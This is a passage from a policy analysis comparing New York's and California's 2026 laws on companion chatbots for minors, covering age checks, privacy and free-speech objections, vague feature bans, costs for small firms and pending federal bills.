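Her lie gains her nothing by itself in New York, unlike in California, but she may still pass the age check by mistake. Under the error figures assumed earlier for face scans, about 12% of people who have just turned 15 would pass if the pass mark were 18, and fewer than 1% if it were 21. An older sister could also take the scan for her. The law applies to anyone physically in New York, so she keeps her rights if she uses a VPN to appear elsewhere, but the company may not realise that the law covers her.

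California's law is much easier on a 40-year-old, who only has to type a date into his phone. In New York he has to provide real evidence of his age or use a chatbot that can't remember him. Losing that memory matters little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it takes away most of what a companion chatbot offers a lonely man who talks to it every evening.

### Privacy, anonymity and free speech

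The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in May 2026 that AB 1043 and its draft amendments threatened users' speech, privacy and security. It objected especially to a proposal to make every web browser and website request users' ages. Legislators dropped that proposal from the final text and exempted open-source operating systems, which EFF had said would improve the law.

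Those changes don't fully answer the privacy objection. Under AB 1043, app developers receive only an age band, and companies may not share it for unrelated purposes. But every developer, including any who shouldn't be trusted with the information, still learns which users are children. That risk seems smaller than the risk from millions of stored passport scans, but it is a risk to children's safety, which the law is meant to protect.

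New York's law requires more of adults. The Business Council complained that it makes everyone go through an age check. The law addresses this by requiring companies to delete age data immediately after a check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and by barring them from using it for anything else. A company could meet the anonymity condition by having an outside firm examine the user and report only that the user is over 18. The firm would still see the user's face or document, so the user would have to trust it.

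Supporters think such checks can be made safe enough. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, called for "privacy-protective" age assurance and said that no one under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots. The organisation isn't a neutral judge of the law. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), its fact sheet supporting the bill, says the bill was written in partnership with the state's attorney general.

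The free-speech objection is about what minors can read and whether adults must identify themselves to read it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group, thinks a law can avoid much of this problem by regulating design. In a letter on AB 1709, EPIC (2026) wrote that the First Amendment leaves "ample room" for child-safety laws, but that a flat ban on minors' accounts raised serious concerns. EPIC supported the bill after legislators rewrote it to target addictive features. Lecher reports that EFF still asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that it defined those features so broadly that it amounted to a ban for under-16s.

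New York's law fits EPIC's approach in one respect, because a 15-year-old can keep using the chatbot. But a chatbot's features are harder to separate from speech than autoplay is. A rule against presenting output as a personal opinion directly limits what the chatbot can write, and it also applies to adults who haven't proved their age.

Courts have so far ruled on related questions. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It reasoned that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling helps New York defend its rule on sexually explicit material, but much less its rules on flattery and opinions, which aren't obscene even for minors. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at that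 early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the point.

### Vague terms and small companies

New York's list is broad enough to cover some harmless uses. A pupil rehearsing a scene might ask a chatbot to play Juliet, but the text bars fictional human characters. "Well done, that's a clever solution" might count as flattery. California's law is more careful about flattery and bars only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

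New York's rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a teenager describes suicidal thoughts on Monday night and returns on Tuesday evening, the chatbot is not allowed to use what she said. New York's text has no exception for emergencies, whereas California's SB 1119 lets a chatbot keep information it needs to ensure a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law, and this is probably the most urgent problem for those regulations to address.

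Business groups got some clearer wording in California. In April 2026, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce objected that a draft of SB 1119 gave companies duties towards "users" without defining the word, so rules meant for children might apply to adults (CalChamber, 2026). The final text mostly says "child user" instead.

New York's S9051B has no exemption based on size, so small companies face the same age-check rule as OpenAI. At Ofcom's median of about 6p per check, checking 2,000 users would cost around £120. Legal risk is the bigger worry. If a court counted each of those users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, though it would be unlikely to impose that much on a small firm. California is more lenient on one expensive duty, as SB 1119 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from independent safety audits until 2032.

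The Business Council also warned that companies might withdraw AI study tools, which would hurt poorer students who use them instead of a private tutor. A company could keep offering such a tool without checking ages if it removed the 12 features, so the law doesn't force it to withdraw. But a small firm might still leave the state because it is hard to guarantee that a chatbot never flatters anyone.

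Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, answered the technology and business groups by pointing to Adam Raine's death. His argument strongly supports the rule against facilitating suicide but gives less support to the age check, because a chatbot shouldn't facilitate an adult's suicide either, and New York could have applied the rule to everyone.

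### The federal bills

Two bills in Congress would apply nationally. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and ban AI companions for minors. Its effect on the 15-year-old would be much like that of Character.AI's ban, except that the company would have to verify her age before she could start.

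The CHATBOT Act relies more on parents. It would create "family accounts" that let them manage a child's chatbot use. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that by early August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee had unanimously passed a package including such accounts. Family accounts help parents who set them up, but they wouldn't cover a teenager who had a separate account with an adult birthdate unless the company identified her as a minor some other way.

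The House of Representatives had already passed a children's safety package on 29 June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. The main dispute is whether companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The senators want this duty, but the House version omits it. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

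In late October, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. New York's age checks will have begun by then.
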